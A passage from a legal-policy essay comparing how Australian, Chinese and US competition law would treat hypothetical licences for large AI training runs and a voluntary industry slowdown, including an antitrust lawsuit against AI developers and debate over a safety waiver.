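The Australian test is the strictest necessity test considered here. It covers every restriction on competition, so a developer doesn't need to find a hidden number in Version C or prove that Version A discriminates. The WTO test excuses a government if the alternative is too expensive or difficult, but the Australian wording makes no such exception. A government that passes the necessity part can still fail on costs and benefits, which, according to Regan, WTO judges have never really weighed.

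Read literally, though, the second part tests only whether the government needs to restrict competition at all, not whether it has chosen the mildest restriction. If Victoria could show that large runs cannot be made safe without some kind of licence, it might claim to have passed even with a cap of five. Office of Impact Analysis guidance for federal departments has the same form, since its test is whether the government could reach its objectives "without restricting competition". But reviews under the 1995 agreement did have to consider alternatives, so a literal reading would probably not have been enough to justify a careless cap.

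Australia's nine governments renewed the National Competition Policy on 29 November 2024. The Council on Federal Financial Relations' *Intergovernmental Agreement on National Competition Policy* extends the test from legislation to major government decisions and rewrites its second part. A decision now fails if another approach would achieve the objectives, restrict competition less, and produce net benefits at least as high. This closes the gap, because the alternatives now include milder restrictions as well as no restriction. But it also loosens the test, because a government may reject a milder rule that has lower net benefits.

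The earlier invented figures illustrate the difference. A catastrophe costs $10 trillion, and Version A leaves a yearly risk of 0.12%. Suppose Victoria wants a risk of no more than 0.1%. The cap of five would reduce it to 0.05%, and stricter criteria for all twelve developers would reduce it to 0.06%, so either would meet the target. The costs below are also invented.

| Option, compared with Version A | Safety benefit a year | Cost to the community a year | Net benefit |
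|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of five | $7 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Stricter criteria, if cheap | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Stricter criteria, if expensive | $6 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |

The cap passes the 2024 test if the stricter criteria are expensive, but fails if they are cheap, because a milder rule then meets the objective and is better value. Under a strict reading of the 1995 test, the cap would fail in both cases. It would also fail if it cost more than $7 billion a year, whatever the alternatives. But Victoria could make the benefits of almost any cap outweigh its costs by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

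Victoria would also have to satisfy a separate principle on the national market, which lets a state create a material barrier to suppliers from other states only if "particular local conditions" justify it and the restriction passes the same two-part test. Large training runs are no more dangerous in Melbourne than in Sydney, so this might be the hardest requirement for a state licence to meet, though it would not apply to a federal licence.

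Australian competition law exempts conduct that a state statute specifically authorises, so Victoria could let its five licence holders agree on a pace. Victoria would have to notify the federal competition authority within 30 days. The federal government can override the exemption, but more than four months after the notice it must first publish a report from the National Competition Council, an independent adviser. The Council would have to say whether restricting competition is the only way to achieve the statute's objectives, and this is the one place where the older, stricter wording survives.

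Governments have until 31 December 2026 to implement the new obligations and are moving at different speeds. Queensland's guidance for its departments, *Assessing competition impacts* (Office of Best Practice Regulation, 2025), still describes the test for legislation that restricts competition. The South Australian Government's *South Australia Implementation Timetable* lists an updated assessment framework among the work to do.

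None of this gives a developer who is refused a licence a right to sue. Disagreements about the agreement go to officials and then to ministers, and the Council can only review and advise. Funding puts some pressure on the states. Between 1995 and 2005 the federal government tied payments to progress on reform, and the new agreements come with a $900 million fund, according to the Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance's *Revitalisation of National Competition Policy*. The fund pays for a programme of reforms, so it would not obviously make a state drop an AI licence that its voters wanted.

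A developer from another state could challenge a Victorian cap in court under the Australian constitution, which guarantees free trade between the states. In 2008 the High Court used that guarantee to strike down a Western Australian ban that kept out Betfair, an online betting exchange licensed in Tasmania. But the guarantee prohibits only protectionism, so a cap that treated Sydney and Melbourne companies alike would probably survive, even if it failed the two-part test.

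### China's fair competition review

China has required officials to apply a similar test since 2016 and strengthened the test's legal basis with *公平竞争审查条例*, the Fair Competition Review Regulations, which took effect in August 2024. Officials who draft a law, regulation or policy that affects business must review its effect on competition, and they may not issue it if it fails the review. The requirement also covers technical standards and memoranda with companies.

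Guangdong would find it hard to adopt any version of the invented law alone. China keeps a national list of industries in which companies need permission to operate. The market regulator's detailed rules, 国家市场监督管理总局's *公平竞争审查条例实施办法* (2025), bar provinces from adding licences outside that list, or getting the same result by calling a licence a certification or a filing. They also bar entry conditions that clearly exceed what is needed, which would be the obvious objection to the private data centre in Version C. Officials may not discriminate by company size either, but a fixed cost applies to all companies equally, so a small developer would have to argue that it is disguised discrimination.

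The regulations accept four kinds of reason for restricting competition:

- national security and development interests
- scientific and technological progress and the country's capacity to innovate
- public interests such as saving energy, protecting the environment and disaster relief
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations provide for.

AI safety could come under the first or the third. But the drafters must also show that no alternative would harm competition less, and set a reasonable time limit or a condition that ends the measure. The market regulator's rules define the time limit as the shortest period that achieves the aim, and the ending condition has to be clear and specific.

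A permanent cap of five would fail because it has no end point, even if it were the safest option available. Guangdong could fix this by having the cap expire after two years unless a new review renewed it. Version D looks better suited to the Chinese test because a pause is temporary, but a pause that lasts "until the regulator is satisfied" has no clear condition for ending. It would need to list the tests developers must pass. No WTO rule requires an end date for a safety measure, so China's test is stricter than the general exceptions on this point.

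China's regulations also forbid officials from forcing companies into a monopoly agreement or helping them form one, and the regulator's rules bar officials from using a memorandum to guide companies into one. A Chinese ministry that got five developers to agree to a common pace of development would therefore need one of the four exceptions. A German ministry that did the same would have trouble under the EU Court of Justice's Van Eycke judgment.

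The weak point is enforcement, in which officials oversee other officials. Departments review their own policies, and the provincial market regulator reviews those of the provincial government. Anyone can report a violation, and the regulator normally has 60 days to investigate. It can press officials to correct the policy, summon their superiors, recommend discipline, or refer a serious abuse to the antitrust authorities.

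In March 2026 China's market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, proposed changes to its fair competition review rules, saying it wanted to prevent officials from applying the exceptions too widely (*市场监管总局关于《公平竞争审查条例实施办法（修正草案征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的公告*, 2026). A local regulator that approved an exception would have to report it to the next level up within 15 working days, and the drafters would need an outside assessment unless the measure was secret. An AI licence that rested on classified evidence could probably avoid the outside assessment.

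China's central government has much more freedom than a province to require such a licence. The ban on new approval procedures covers only unlawful ones, and a national law would make the licence lawful. The fourth exception also lets legislation create further exceptions. If the central government adopted Version B, the review would be a step in drafting and would do little to prevent adoption.

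### State laws in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the main federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, does not apply to a state's own decisions. The Supreme Court held this in Parker v. Brown (1943), where a raisin grower challenged a California programme that restricted sales to keep prices up. If California adopted Version B or C, no court would examine under antitrust law whether five developers were enough or whether safety required the cap.

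The immunity is narrower when companies take part in the decision. Since a 1980 case about wine prices, private parties can claim it only if the state has clearly stated a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what they do. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied it to North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held most of the seats. The board had told people who were not dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and no state official had reviewed that decision. If California let a board of engineers from the leading AI companies issue licences, the board could be challenged on the same ground unless state officials reviewed each decision on its merits.

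The state would also have to examine the limits in any agreed pace of development and be able to reject them. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the defence of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol with the knowledge of some government employees, because only the procedure set by Congress could give them immunity. AI companies that coordinated at the informal request of the White House would be in a similar position.

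A company challenging California's cap would rely on the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution. The clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from it that a state may not unduly burden that trade even if Congress has not legislated. Opponents of state AI laws invoke this rule, arguing that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state that controls training in effect makes policy for the other 49.

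The argument is strongest if the state favours its own companies. If California reserved its five licences for developers with headquarters there, courts would almost certainly strike the law down. A state can save a discriminatory law only by proving that it has a legitimate local purpose and no non-discriminatory way to achieve it. Maine proved this in 1986 for its ban on imported baitfish, which could carry parasites that inspectors had no good way to detect.

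Courts treat a neutral cap much more leniently. The challenger has to prove that the burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, and few succeed. In 2023 pork producers challenged a Californian law against selling meat from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the law affected farms across the country. The Supreme Court upheld it and refused to strike it down automatically because of those effects. A Californian limit on training runs inside California would have less reach beyond the state than the pork law. California would have more difficulty if it required a licence for runs in Texas because the finished model was sold in Los Angeles, but the pork ruling would help it even then.

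Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws. A June 2026 draft bill would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). States could not have required licences for training runs during that time. Opposition to such limits is strong, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main federal proposals in December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

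### The slowdown lawsuit

A court in California may soon have to decide how antitrust law treats a slowdown in AI development that no government has ordered. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the leading developers to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They allege that rivals agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

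The complaint in Buist v. Anthropic relies almost entirely on public statements and contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite OpenAI's statements that it would not wait for an exemption and that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

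The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Executives can praise a rival's essay without committing to follow it, and Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that the other executives endorsed "variations" of the proposal, which suggests that they had not settled any terms. The weeks of private work are better evidence of an agreement, though the companies may only have been exchanging information about security. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost because a chatbot improved more slowly.

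The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On that view, Anthropic's decision to delay its next model would be lawful if Anthropic made it alone. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They stress in the complaint that no agency compelled the conduct.

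If Congress ordered the same slowdown, there would be no such claim, even though consumers would lose just as much. Version B would go further and shut out seven companies, but the Sherman Act would give them no claim against the legislature.

Under US antitrust law, safety is a poor defence for a private agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The engineers' society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A WTO panel would have considered the same argument from a government. US antitrust law leaves the choice between safety and competition to legislatures and does not require them to justify it.

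### Whether the companies need a waiver

The request for a waiver has met with skepticism. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

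Others doubt that a waiver is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law.

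That statement would cover a warning about a new way for agents to escape their test environment. It does not clearly cover Amodei's proposal, because the agencies had threat data in mind, not output, strategy or release dates. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have since approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

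In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. One expert, citing the engineers' case, worried that if the agencies accepted safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, they would then accept other social goals too. Another thought the developers had already shown that they had the wrong incentives, and preferred regulation in advance.

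A licence would be one form of that regulation. If the government set the safety criteria and the pace, the companies would not need an agreement or a waiver. But Ferguson objected to "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and Version B would be such a barrier even without an exemption. A German court, an Australian review or a Chinese regulator could ask whether safety required it. In the United States, the legislature that wrote the law would decide that question.
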